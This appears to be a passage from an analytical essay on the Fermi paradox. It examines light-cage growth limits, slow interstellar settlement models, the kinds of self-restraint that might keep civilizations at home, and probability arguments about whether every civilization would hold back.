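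Von Hoerner had approached the same limit by asking when a population growing by 2 percent a year would need its frontier to move at the speed of light, c. For any growth rate r, this happens at a radius R = 3c/r. The engineer Colin McInnes, who named this sphere the light cage in 2002, assumed growth of 1 percent a year, which gives a radius of 300 light-years. Beyond that radius, the population can keep growing at the same rate only by becoming more crowded.

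According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, McInnes started from a sphere the size of the Earth and found that the civilization would reach the cage after 8,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith get the same radius but only 4,400 years. The times differ because McInnes kept the number of people per unit of volume constant, as if people could fill the space between the stars as densely as they fill the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith count only starlight, and a sphere of that size contains about 450,000 stars. Mullan and Haqq-Misra count habitable planets. With population growth of 0.87 to 1.23 percent a year, they expect humanity to reach its cage in 800 to 1,400 years, at a radius of roughly 230 to 330 light-years.

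Slower ships make the cage much smaller. Wiley considered a frontier that advances at a twentieth of the speed of light, which allows for pauses between voyages. At 1 percent growth, the cage then has a radius of 15 light-years, contains 52 stars and fills up after 7,000 years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the radius is 3 light-years. No other star is that close to the Sun, so exponential growth at 1 percent would outrun the ships before they reached one.

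Wiley noted that the number of stars inside the frontier grows with the cube of the radius only up to about 1,000 light-years, roughly the thickness of the Galaxy's disc. Beyond that it grows with the square, so the sustainable growth rate falls from 3/t to 2/t. A civilization also cannot sustain exponential growth indefinitely by using each region of space more intensively. In a mailing-list post, Anders Sandberg cited the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a bounded region can hold, and concluded that in the long run nothing can grow faster than the cube of time. He allowed exceptions for faster-than-light travel, linked wormholes and a violation of the bound, none of which is known to be possible.

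### What the light cage leaves open

The frontier of Hart's travellers advances at a constant tenth of the speed of light, so their growth rate never exceeds 3/t. They stay within the limit throughout and still cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. The light cage therefore explains the silence only if reaching it does lasting damage.

McInnes thought that once the frontier could go no faster, crowding would increase until the whole society collapsed, perhaps with too few resources left to try again. The society could avoid this by switching in time to logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling. But McInnes also considered a civilization that grows exponentially at its frontier and levels off wherever resources run short. It would fill the Galaxy in a few million years. He doubted that it would keep expanding indefinitely, and cited a model by Geoffrey Landis in which some colonies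 never send out ships.

A collapse that began in the crowded centre would also have to reach the frontier to end the spread. Wright and colleagues object that McInnes treats widely separated colonies as one shared economy, when they should behave more or less independently. Wiley tried to estimate how much emigration from one system could add to crowding in another. He imagined a version of Daedalus, a design for a fusion-powered starship, that carried 200 colonists. Collecting enough helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere for one ship would take about twenty years. If the ships went to four neighbouring colonies in turn, each colony would receive an average of 2.5 people a year. More mining would allow more ships, but von Hoerner had calculated that 200,000 people a day would have to leave just to keep the Earth's population level. With numbers anywhere near Wiley's, emigration cannot relieve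 crowding at home or cause much of it elsewhere.

Unless a collapse spreads, the argument from growth has a logical gap. A civilization whose energy use keeps growing beyond the output of its star must expand to other stars. But we would have to assume that growth is the only reason to leave before concluding that a civilization will stay at home once its growth stops.

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis point out that the Kardashev scale combines two separate assumptions, that a civilization's energy use will increase and that the region it occupies will grow. Combining them makes the difference easy to miss. They compared ten invented but internally consistent scenarios for the Earth in a thousand years' time. In one, called "Golden Age", people can use everything from Venus to Neptune but consume only about a third more energy than we do. In another, "Ouroboros", people use more than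 twice as much energy as in "Golden Age" but go no further than the Moon. Because the scenarios are invented, they don't show what is likely, and these two stay within one planetary system. But they are coherent futures in which energy use and territory do not rise together.

### How little growth it takes to fill the Galaxy

Settlement between stars can continue even if every mature colony has stopped growing. Suppose each settled system keeps a stable population and founds one lasting colony every 10,000 years. A new colony has to grow at first, but 200 settlers growing by 1 percent a year become ten million in about 1,100 years. The colony can then hold its population steady for almost 9,000 years before sending out a ship of its own.

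If the number of settled systems doubles every 10,000 years, it passes 100 billion, enough to cover that many stars, after 37 doublings (2³⁷ is about 137 billion), or 370,000 years. The total population would be growing by only 0.007 percent a year. Wright and colleagues compare this to the first human migrations out of Africa. The number of tribes could increase as long as there was empty land to walk to, whatever happened to the size of each tribe.

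The doubling could not continue for that long, because colonies in the interior would soon have no empty stars within reach. The time needed to fill the Galaxy would then depend on the distance to be crossed. If each ship flies five light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 50 years, and each new colony waits 10,000 years before launching its own ship, the frontier needs about 130 million years to cover the 65,000 light-years that Hart's travellers crossed in 650,000 years. That is little more than 1 percent of the age of the Galaxy.

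How slow would growth have to be for the growth rate itself to explain an unfilled Galaxy? If distance were no obstacle, a civilization that started from one system and had ten billion years to reach 100 billion would need a growth rate of

r = ln(10¹¹) / 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

That is 2.5 billionths a year, or one doubling every 270 million years. At this rate, a population of eight billion would gain 20 people a year. Growth of a tenth of a percent a year, which most people would call slow, is 400,000 times faster. The rate is the net increase in settled systems, so a civilization could found colonies much more often if nearly all of them died out. A younger civilization could grow somewhat faster, but even one only a billion years old would have to take at least 27 million years for each doubling.

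The sustainability solution therefore requires more than "slower growth" in the ordinary sense. Either the number of settled systems must hardly increase at all, or something must make the distances between stars much harder to cross than Hart supposed.

### Newman and Sagan's slow frontier

William Newman and Carl Sagan made the best-known attempt to show that settlement would be slow, published in *Icarus* in 1981. In an earlier report version, *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), they accuse Hart of confusing the speed of a ship with the speed of the frontier, which is slower because a colony needs time before it can launch ships of its own. They joke that the American exploration of the solar system is a fifth-order Phoenician venture, because the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, and the Iberians reached America. Each step took centuries or millennia.

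Waiting times alone do not slow the frontier very much. Eric Jones simulated settlement with such delays and found it hard to slow the frontier below about a tenth of the ships' speed. If the ships travel at a tenth of light speed, a frontier that slow would still fill the Galaxy in about ten million years. Newman and Sagan replied that Jones had assumed continued exponential growth, because the number of colonists in his simulation rose with the number of full planets.

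They thought it could not. Citing von Hoerner's calculation for growth of 2 percent, they argued that every society, whatever its biology or customs, has to bring its growth close to zero to avoid severe overcrowding. They also suggested that an advanced society might abolish ageing. Immortals would have to limit births even more strictly than mortals, and they might consider starship travel an unreasonable risk. If caution is inherited, natural selection would favour people who stay at home.

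Newman and Sagan took their mathematics from ecology, where it describes the spread of animals such as muskrats. On each planet the population N follows the logistic equation

dN/dt = γN(1 − N/Nₛ),

where γ is the growth rate and Nₛ is the largest population the planet can support. People also move between planets in a process of diffusion, and how readily they move depends on how crowded their planet is. Diffusion is slow because it has no preferred direction. Newman and Sagan introduce it with a drunkard who staggers at random from one lamppost to the next, to the left as often as to the right. After 10,000 such moves he is typically only about 100 lampposts from where he started. Their equations for settlement are more complicated, but in both of their main models only the worlds at the frontier contribute to further expansion.

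The results depend heavily on whether the population can grow. If it grows until each planet is full, settlers from the nearest other civilization reach the Earth after 30 million years. With zero population growth, they need 13 billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy. Newman and Sagan called the dependence on their other numerical choices "entrancingly weak". They concluded that the Earth is unsettled because nearby civilizations would lose interest in colonizing before they got through the many worlds available. Drake later cited the work as showing that settling the entire Galaxy would take about as long as the age of the Galaxy, but the figures in the 1978 report are for the arrival of the nearest civilization.

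The 30-million-year result is a problem for the idea that limits to growth explain the silence, because each planet's population in that model stops growing when the planet is full, yet the frontier keeps moving. The 13-billion-year result requires births to equal deaths everywhere, even on worlds that are still almost empty, so new colonies can gain people only at the expense of old ones. Without growth, ten billion people divided equally among 100 billion stars would come to one person for every ten stars. A sustainable civilization doesn't need so strict a rule, because a planet with few people can add more without running short of resources.

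### Settlement with very slow ships

Wright and colleagues set out to find the longest time that settlement could reasonably take. They assumed ships that travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as our interplanetary probes, and have a range of about 33 light-years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. A voyage to the nearest stars takes on the order of 100,000 years, so a colony launches about ten ships before the first one arrives.

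Stars in the disc of the Galaxy move relative to one another at about the same speed as these ships. A colony therefore has new neighbours every 100,000 years or so, many of them unsettled, and can send its next ten ships to them. Its daughter colonies drift away in other directions and do the same. Wright and colleagues compare the process to the mixing of a gas. The motion of the stars keeps carrying settled systems into empty regions, so there is no lasting interior where colonies run out of targets.

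The Galaxy's rotation also spreads colonies, because stars at different distances from the centre take different times to complete an orbit, so colonies that start close together end up far apart. Ships could also gain speed from the gravity of halo stars, which pass through the disc about ten times faster than disc stars move relative to one another, and so reach stars some 330 light-years away. Wright and colleagues conclude from an order-of-magnitude argument that the civilization would fill the Galaxy in 100 million to a billion years. A later simulation, described on the page *SETI & Technosignatures*, also included the motion of stars and found that the Galaxy fills readily.

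| | Newman and Sagan, zero growth | Newman and Sagan, growth until planets are full | Wright and colleagues, slow ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | Crowding | Crowding | Any reason |
| Total population | Constant | Rises as planets fill | Rises as colonies multiply |
| Stars | Fixed | Fixed | Moving |
| Colonies that drive expansion | Those at the frontier | Those at the frontier | All of them |
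| Result | 13 billion years to reach the Earth | 30 million years to reach the Earth | 100 million to 1 billion years to fill the Galaxy |

Wright and colleagues attribute much of Newman and Sagan's long timescale to the assumption that stars are fixed. But with a launch every 10,000 years, settlers would not need moving stars to spread much faster. If each slow ship flew five light-years straight outward between fixed stars, each step would take about 60,000 years including the wait, and the settlers would cover Hart's 65,000 light-years in 780 million years. Detours would lengthen the journey, but not to anywhere near 13 billion years unless the settlers wandered a great deal.

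The motion of stars matters far more if launches are rare. Suppose each colony founds a new one only once in ten million years. With fixed stars and five-light-year steps, the frontier would take 130 billion years to cross the same distance. With moving stars, each colony drifts a long way between launches and nearly always has empty systems within reach, so the number of colonies can keep doubling. Thirty-seven doublings then take 370 million years. Mixing might be less thorough than this assumes, which would add to the total, but Wright and colleagues' conclusion would probably hold even if the launch rate were a thousand times lower than the one they chose.

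The spread between stars would end if nobody had a reason to launch. In Newman and Sagan's models people spread out because of crowding, so a society that keeps its numbers down has little reason to leave. Wright and colleagues consider this motive implausible, since emigration would not relieve the crowding and people who left on a slow ship to escape it would spend the rest of their lives on board. They point out that Europeans first settled the Americas and Australia in small numbers and for many social and political reasons, once they had ships that could make the crossing. The comparison is loose, because those settlers could trade with Europe and some could go home, while a colony around another star would offer its founders' home world almost nothing. Still, the example shows that people sometimes settle distant places without being driven out by hunger or lack of space.

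Mullan and Haqq-Misra, who favour the sustainability solution, nearly concede that a civilization could spread without growing. If population growth falls to zero, they write, crowding no longer drives colonization, and a civilization could divide itself up around the Galaxy on any timescale it liked. That includes timescales far shorter than the age of the Galaxy. Stability may even make spreading more likely, since a civilization that lasts a hundred million years gives its members that long to decide to launch a ship. It remains a counterexample to universal expansion only if it has a lasting reason not to expand.

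## Kinds of self-restraint, and which of them rule out expansion

Writers on the Fermi paradox have proposed five lasting reasons for a civilization to stay at home: care for the home environment, a preference for efficiency, a turn towards inward computation, fear of self-replicating machines, and respect for other worlds. Each reason limits something different and depends on certain facts or values continuing to hold.

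We can test how much each kind of self-restraint rules out by asking whether it would forbid a single small probe, or an archive that a civilization keeps around a second star as a copy of its knowledge. A probe that flies past a star and stops transmitting is hardly expansion, but a lasting archive is expansion on a tiny scale, because the civilization's machines have settled in another system. A civilization whose restraint permits an archive may still never build one, but for some other reason.

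### A steady state for ecological reasons

Haqq-Misra and Baum describe civilizations that grow more slowly and live within their resources to avoid collapse. This restraint lasts as long as resources really are limited and people accept that limit.

A probe would use very little of such an energy budget. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers a ten-kilogram probe that travels at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what humanity generates in five seconds. Building, launching and braking the probe would take more energy, but humanity generates even a thousand times as much in about 75 minutes. An archive around another star would run on that star's light and need nothing more from home. Ivliev therefore thinks slow, quiet expansion may be the rational form of sustainable expansion.

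A society may also be unable to hold steady for so long. Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, imagines a civilization that never leaves its planetary system but remakes its planets and watches life evolve on them. Nielsen doubts that it could remain stagnant while taking in so much new knowledge. A population can stay level while its ideas change, but people may then change their minds about the limit too.

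Sagan and Newman expected their cautious immortals to keep "a profound commitment to stasis". Nielsen points out that some people seek out danger. If only one percent of seven billion people wanted to travel between the stars, there would be 70 million volunteers.

### Efficiency instead of size

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) contrasts two models of an advanced civilization. The "empire-state" spreads among the stars and keeps adding territory and population. The "city-state" tries to do more with what it has, and deliberately stays compact because distance makes it less efficient. It can still grow enormously, since it may use all the energy of its own planetary system.

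Distance slows a computer by delaying signals between its parts. Light can travel the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. If a computer had parts around both stars, a message from one part to the other and its reply would take over eight years.

Ćirković also argues that the usual motives for expansion are biological. Natural selection favours organisms that have many offspring and fill every available niche. If a civilization's members become machines or uploaded minds, they have no genes to pass on, and these motives should fade. They may prefer shaping a digital world, which they can change at will, to rearranging matter around distant stars.

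Ćirković also thinks that the death of a star doesn't force anyone to leave. Fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković expects the gravity of the star's remnant to supply at least ten times as much. This is right for neutron stars and black holes, but a sunlike star ends as a white dwarf. Matter that falls onto a white dwarf releases only about a ten-thousandth of its mass as energy, far less than fusion does.

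A civilization with modest needs could stay anyway. If it learned to fuse ordinary hydrogen, as stars do, the hydrogen in Jupiter would supply humanity's present 10¹³ watts for more than 10²¹ years. A city-state using as much power as the Sun emits would use up the same hydrogen in about 70 million years. Efficiency is therefore a good reason to stay only if the civilization also limits its growth.

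The argument about motives has a weakness, because not all reasons to expand are biological. Omohundro's chess robot has no genes, yet it would acquire more resources because they help it reach its goal. Communication delay matters only for tasks whose parts must keep exchanging information, so an archive could go a thousand years without contact and work just as well.

Ćirković supports the model with history, counting no more than two dozen empires against countless city-states. He admits that this is among the weakest arguments. The Greek city-states, one of the examples, were also among the most active colonizers of the ancient world. Corinth founded Syracuse, and Phocaea founded Massalia, now Marseille. The daughter cities were largely independent, so the Greeks spread around the Mediterranean without building an empire.

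Ćirković's city-states watch the Galaxy with tiny interstellar probes, much as Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad, and they may fetch resources from nearby systems. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković grouped the sustainability solution with these compact models and called the resulting civilization "possibly slowly expanding". A preference for efficiency rules out a tightly connected empire but permits both the probes and the archive.

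### Turning inward

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, takes compactness to its limit. He proposed that advanced civilizations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computation until they reach something like a black hole and in effect leave our universe. They give up activity in ordinary space because inward computation is worth more to them. Smart expected a general process of development to lead every advanced civilization to this end. If so, they hardly choose it, and this probably doesn't count as self-restraint.

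Ivliev objects that a civilization can turn inward and still keep a backup elsewhere. Let p be the chance of a disaster at home that would end the civilization, V the value it places on its own survival, and c the cost of a backup in the same units. Ivliev's condition for sending one is

pV > c.

Sending probes to other stars could take very little energy. Ivliev imagines sending one probe to each of 10,000 nearby stars over 10,000 years. For a civilization that uses 10¹⁶ watts, one probe's kinetic energy is about a seven-billionth of the energy it uses in a year. Even if the civilization values its survival only as much as all the energy it uses in those 10,000 years, the probes are worth the energy if the chance of disaster in that time is above one in seven billion. Ivliev concludes that only a civilization that faces no risk, or places no value on its long-term future, would put everything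 into inward computation.

But this assumes that the backup would save everything of value. If it would save only a share s, the condition becomes psV > c. A civilization that cares about its science and history can archive most of what it values, but one that cares only about continuing a single vast, dense computation might save almost nothing that way. Its s would then be close to zero, and it could rationally refuse to make the backup. Transcension therefore rules out the archive only if nothing outside the computation matters to the civilization.

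### Refusing to build self-replicating probes

Sagan and Newman made the best-known case for this kind of restraint in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", a 1983 reply to Tipler. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains, they thought it solipsistic to suppose that only humans had produced a technological civilization. They also argued that a wise civilization would never build Tipler's probes, because a copying error might produce one that attacked its makers or reproduced without limit, and its descendants could turn the whole Galaxy into more probes.

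*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives the result as about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations. With the thousand-ton payload that Tipler assumed, that many probes would weigh billions of times more than the Galaxy, so they would run out of material before reaching that number. This limit does not reduce the danger, because 51 doublings from one machine would use up a mass equal to our asteroid belt, which would take about 5,000 years at one doubling per century.

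The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised the same worry in the letters pages of Physics Today in 1982, noting that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines' instructions. But he did not expect every civilization to refuse to launch such probes. He thought some might launch them but keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light-years.

Tipler had already answered the objection in his 1980 paper. Wiley reports that he conceded that probes might mutate but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so basic that a faulty copy never starts working. Wiley also compares the risk with that of cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion acts of copying, whereas a human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. At the same rate of failure,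 the risk for the whole Galaxy would be a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

The comparison is limited because a cancer normally dies with its host, while a runaway probe could keep spreading, so even one escape matters. To keep the chance of any escape in 100 billion copyings below 1 percent, the chance of each copying going dangerously wrong must be less than one in ten trillion.

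Engineering can probably meet that standard for random errors. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, suggests error-correcting codes such as the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of information in a 23-bit block and can repair up to three errors per block. If copying flips each bit independently with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of four or more errors in a block is about 10⁻³². Even with a trillion-bit program and 100 billion copyings, the chance that any block becomes unrepairable is less than one in ten billion.

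A code of this kind protects the original instructions, including any design mistakes, and it would not stop someone from changing the instructions on purpose. Wiley replies that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would recognize a dangerous offspring. He argues that anyone who cannot imagine wise human explorers running amok should not expect it of probes. But an intelligent probe might also come to disagree with its makers, as human colonists have often done.

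Ellery would therefore also limit the number of copies. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a design modelled on the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. Each machine's memory ends in a tail of blank cells, and each replication removes one. Once they are gone, the next copy loses part of its instructions.

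Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce enough probes for the whole Galaxy if each probe made two others. But Ellery's first flights cover only ten light-years, taking a century at a tenth of the speed of light, so 24 flights of that length would end 240 light-years from home. Covering the 65,000 light-years of Hart's scenario would take 6,500 generations at ten light-years per flight, or 24 generations with flights averaging 2,700 light-years. A strict cap thus makes the probes safer largely by keeping them close to home, much as Benford expected.

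Ellery also argues that the probes are too useful for fear to prevail. They could scout for settlers, guard against disaster at home and claim resources first, whereas the only reason not to send them would be indifference to new knowledge. Counting reasons does not settle the matter, because one reason can outweigh many. If q is the chance that the probes themselves destroy their makers, the condition for launching becomes

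(ps − q)V > c.

When q is larger than ps, launching probes is not worthwhile even if it costs nothing. This is the strongest case for the restraint Sagan and Newman describe, but that restraint lasts only while the civilization believes the probes are more dangerous than the disasters they would insure against. Every improvement in the probes' safety therefore weakens the motive for restraint.

A civilization that always refused to build self-copying machines could still send an ordinary probe, leave an archive that never reproduces, or settle other systems with crewed ships, as Hart imagined. Ivliev would also allow limited copying, in which each probe makes two or three others and its makers can switch any of them off. But an order to stop would take a thousand years to reach a probe a thousand light-years away.

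### Leaving other worlds alone

A civilization might also stay away from other worlds out of respect for whatever lives there. Ćirković argues that colonists could not keep an alien biosphere pristine and would probably have to replace it with their own. NASA acted on a similar concern when it changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. If another intelligent species already controlled a world's resources, taking them would be an act of aggression.

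This restraint holds only if the civilization continues to value alien life and believes that its targets have some. Ćirković also allows that harming alien life might be justified if a civilization had no other way to survive.

Most of the material in a planetary system is lifeless, so the restraint is easy to satisfy. Ellery considers it ethical to use the resources of a lifeless system, or to trade for them if someone lives there. Ivliev suggests that probes could observe living worlds without landing and settle on airless bodies. Ćirković also thinks very small research probes could be free of contamination.

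Ethical concern can also favour expansion. Ivliev notes that the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky considered it a duty to spread life and intelligence through the cosmos. A civilization that values life may want to protect other biospheres and also keep a copy of its own somewhere safe.

Only a much stricter principle would rule out the archive, such as treating every other planetary system, with or without life, as a wilderness where nothing may be left. A civilization that held this principle could send a probe past a star but not let it stop there. Neither Ćirković's argument about biospheres nor the one about aggression supports so broad a rule, because a barren asteroid has no life to harm.

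### What each kind forbids

| Kind of restraint | What it limits | Lasts only while | Forbids one small probe? | Forbids an archive at a second star? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological steady state | Population and resource use | The limit is real and people accept it | No | No |
| Preference for efficiency | Spread of closely connected activity | Close contact is worth more than extra resources | No | No |
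| Turning inward | Activity in ordinary space | Inward computation is worth more | Only in the strict form | Only in the strict form |
| Refusal of self-replicating probes | Machines that copy themselves | The danger seems greater than the benefit | Only if it copies itself | Only if it copies itself |
| Respect for living worlds | Contact with alien life | The civilization values that life | No, if it keeps clear of life | No, on a lifeless body |
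| Respect for all other systems | Any lasting presence elsewhere | The civilization values untouched systems | Only if it stays there | Yes |

The milder kinds of self-restraint do not rule out expansion, even in combination. A civilization could live within its ecological means, value efficiency, fear replicators and respect alien life, and still leave an inert archive on an airless rock around a neighboring star.

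The milder kinds of self-restraint might still keep the Galaxy mostly empty. If its probes didn't copy themselves, a civilization that launched one a year would need 100 billion years to send one to each of 100 billion stars. Restraint that permits an archive can therefore help explain why we see nobody, even though it doesn't guarantee that a civilization will stay at its own star.

### Impatience, technical limits and waiting

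Some civilizations would stay at home without having any principle against expanding. The trip might take too long, be too hard, promise too little or be better left for later, and they would go if that changed. A civilization that was able to leave but stayed forever for one of these reasons would still refute the universal thesis.

Impatience is the economic version, which Hosek put forward in 2007. In the Physics Today letters, Drake wrote that he would dare to promote an interstellar mission only if it produced results in about a hundred years. Benford saw no evidence that humans plan research over a thousand years or more. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate r, the yearly percentage by which people value a later benefit less than an immediate one. A benefit B that arrives after t years is worth

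B / (1 + r)ᵗ

today. At 1 percent a year, a benefit that arrives after a 10,000-year voyage must be 1.6 × 10⁴³ times as large as the cost to be worth paying for. At a tenth of a percent, it must be about 22,000 times as large, and at a hundredth of a percent, only 2.7 times.

Tipler thought that the price of a fast probe might fall a thousandfold in 400 years as economies grew, but this would make no practical difference against a factor of 10⁴³. Shorter voyages make far more difference, so impatience is a strong obstacle to slow probes but a weak one to fast ships. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light covers five light-years in 50 years, and at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit at the end of that trip need only be 1.6 times the cost. Each colony can then decide whether to make the next short trip, so nobody has to plan for the whole Galaxy.

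In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) combines technical limits with loss of interest. Corbet supposes that technology everywhere levels off somewhat above ours but far below the level needed to capture a star's whole output. Civilizations at that level could still send probes, since Corbet grants that even near-future technology may reach the nearest stars. They stop because they fear what intelligent probes might become and because they get bored after meeting perhaps a hundred civilizations much like their own.

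In Corbet's example, the Galaxy has 100,000 civilizations whose probes travel at a thousandth of the speed of light. An explorer meets a hundred others within about 1.9 million years, after exploring the region within some 1,800 light-years, or 0.1 percent of the Galaxy. But if all 100,000 explored that much, each place, including the solar system, would on average be within reach of about a hundred of them. Boredom would therefore limit how far each civilization went but would not keep all of them away from us. Corbet's answer is that many civilizations may detect one another's radio leakage and never send probes. He concedes that the weakest part of the argument may be its requirement that every civilization refrain from using self-replicating probes, or that each explorer have enough neighbours to satisfy its curiosity.

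A technical limit can look just like self-restraint from a distance. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes inevitably accumulate errors until they break down, so each civilization that chose to expand fails to get beyond a small sphere of probes around it. Ellery replies that better error correction can prevent the breakdown, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* adds that probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail.

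Waiting is the last of these cases. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible might save its energy until the universe is far colder, when the same energy could power up to 10³⁰ times as many operations. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting is unnecessary. A computer can transfer its waste entropy now to other systems that are still far from equilibrium, and colder surroundings would not improve the exchange.

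Even if a civilization benefited from waiting, that would give it a reason to expand first. Unattended stars burn fuel that it could have saved, and rivals who stayed awake could take the rest.

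## Whether every civilization would have to hold back

Hart objected that any explanation based on alien motives would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history. One example he gave was the Contemplation Hypothesis, that advanced civilizations care about spiritual matters and not about space. This might explain why the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but cultures change, and the Vegans might have been keener to travel a thousand years later. Even if they never changed, the hypothesis would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

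Hart also doubted that social science would ever produce a theory that most advanced civilizations hold back. The only evidence comes from humans, who have settled every part of the globe they could. But a single species is equally weak evidence that other civilizations would expand, and Hart acknowledged that other species need not behave as humans have.

Explanations like the Contemplation Hypothesis commit what Wright and colleagues call the monocultural fallacy. The examples these researchers give include civilizations that do not want to travel, that ruin their climate, or that lose themselves in computer simulations. "Fallacy" is a strong word, because the claim that all civilizations behave alike is not illogical. The mistake is to infer that all civilizations would hold back because some would, without identifying a cause that acts on all of them. The same objection applies within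 a civilization, where a small group that wants to leave may be enough to start expansion.

### How rare the exceptions must be

Suppose that 1,000 capable civilizations have lived in the Galaxy and that each independently had a 99 percent chance of holding back for good. We should expect about ten exceptions, and the chance of none is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004 percent.

For an even chance that all of them hold back, each needs about a 99.93 percent chance of doing so.

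These percentages cover a civilization's whole history, so the chance that it changes its mind in any one period has to be far smaller. Suppose the Vegans reconsider every thousand years, with a one-in-a-million chance each time that they decide to go. Over a billion years they reconsider a million times, and the chance that they always stay is only 37 percent. If 1,000 civilizations reconsidered this often, an even chance of silence would require the chance of deciding to go to be no more than about one in 1.4 billion each time.

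Universal restraint is much more likely if civilizations are rare. If there have been only three, each with a 90 percent chance of holding back, there is a 73 percent chance that all three did. But Wright and colleagues point out that anyone who defends a social explanation this way has conceded that intelligent life is rare, as Hart believed. Rarity would still have to explain why all but three of a hundred billion stars produced no civilization, because restraint would explain only why we have not heard from those three.

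### Kipping's calculation for the whole universe

Kipping extends the argument from our galaxy to all the others. In this model a galaxy becomes "infected" either when someone in it launches a self-spreading technology, such as self-replicating probes, or when a wave of it arrives from another galaxy. The model has only three parameters: the rate λ at which launches occur in each galaxy, the speed of the waves, and the earliest date at which anyone could launch. The share of galaxies infected by today is

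f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed, the starting date and the expansion of the universe, which slows the waves' progress from galaxy to galaxy.

In Kipping's deliberately simple model, galaxies are spread evenly through space, and a wave moves outward at the same speed in every direction, taking over each galaxy almost instantly on cosmic timescales. Infection is permanent, and infected regions no longer produce observers like us.

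The planets of the star Kepler-444 formed 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and the Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. Kipping adds these figures to get a cautious starting date, with no launches until the universe is 7.3 billion years old. Even then, waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would fill half the universe by now if one galaxy in 240,000 had ever produced a launch. Kipping considers it more realistic to start when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, because some rocky planets probably formed earlier than those of Kepler-444. With that start, the threshold for filling half the universe is one launch per million galaxies. A launch rate ten times higher would fill 99.9 percent of it.

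Suppose that the average galaxy has had 1,000 capable civilizations. One launch per million galaxies is then one per billion civilizations, so for even half the universe to stay untouched, each civilization would need a 99.9999999 percent chance of never launching. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) connects the result with the scientist and novelist David Brin's 1983 point that a single exception among a vast number of civilizations is enough.

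The calculation covers only aggressive self-propagation. Kipping distinguishes machines that spread indifferently through everything from a species that gradually settles the worlds it likes. A civilization that founded colonies around a thousand stars and then stopped would not count as a launch in this model, and neither would the slow settlers Haqq-Misra and Baum describe. Some readers of Centauri Dreams objected that no economy would profit from one-way probes, and that nobody knows whether a machine can survive interstellar travel and keep copying itself reliably. If it can't, the launch rate is zero everywhere, whether or not civilizations restrain themselves.

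We also do not know how much we can infer from no wave having reached us. If infected regions contain no observers, we were bound to find ourselves in an uninfected region, even if uninfected regions make up only a thousandth of the universe. Kipping considers two rules of reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist, so our location is hardly any evidence about the launch rate. Under the self-indication assumption, we give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. If observers and launches become more common together, the weight is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when 63 percent of galaxies are infected. With slow waves and the earlier starting date, this peak corresponds to about one and a half launches per million galaxies. The self-indication assumption therefore favours a universe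 in which launches are extremely rare but do happen.

### When civilizations share a reason

All civilizations face the same physics, so their choices may not be independent. Let h be the chance that any one civilization holds back, and let c be the chance that some shared cause settles the matter for all N of them at once. If there is no such cause, they choose independently. The chance that all of them hold back is then

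ch + (1 − c)hᴺ.

With 1,000 civilizations, and h at 99 percent throughout, the result depends almost entirely on c.

| Chance that a shared cause decides for everyone | Chance that all 1,000 hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 49.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 99 percent |

A 10 percent chance of a shared cause makes universal restraint more than 2,000 times as likely as it is with independent choices, without making any single civilization more cautious. The number of civilizations also no longer matters much, because one cause can affect a million as easily as a thousand. A shared cause is the best reply to Hart's arithmetic, but the reply doesn't identify the cause, which must work almost without exception. If each civilization has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unaffected, the chance that all 1,000 hold back is 37 percent, and with 10,000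 civilizations it is about 0.005 percent.

The most promising reason for every civilization to hold back is a danger they would all discover. Sagan and Newman thought any wise civilization would see the risk of runaway probes, and the risk of copying errors does not depend on culture. But civilizations would also have to judge the danger the same way, and those with better engineering or more to fear at home might reasonably decide to launch probes.

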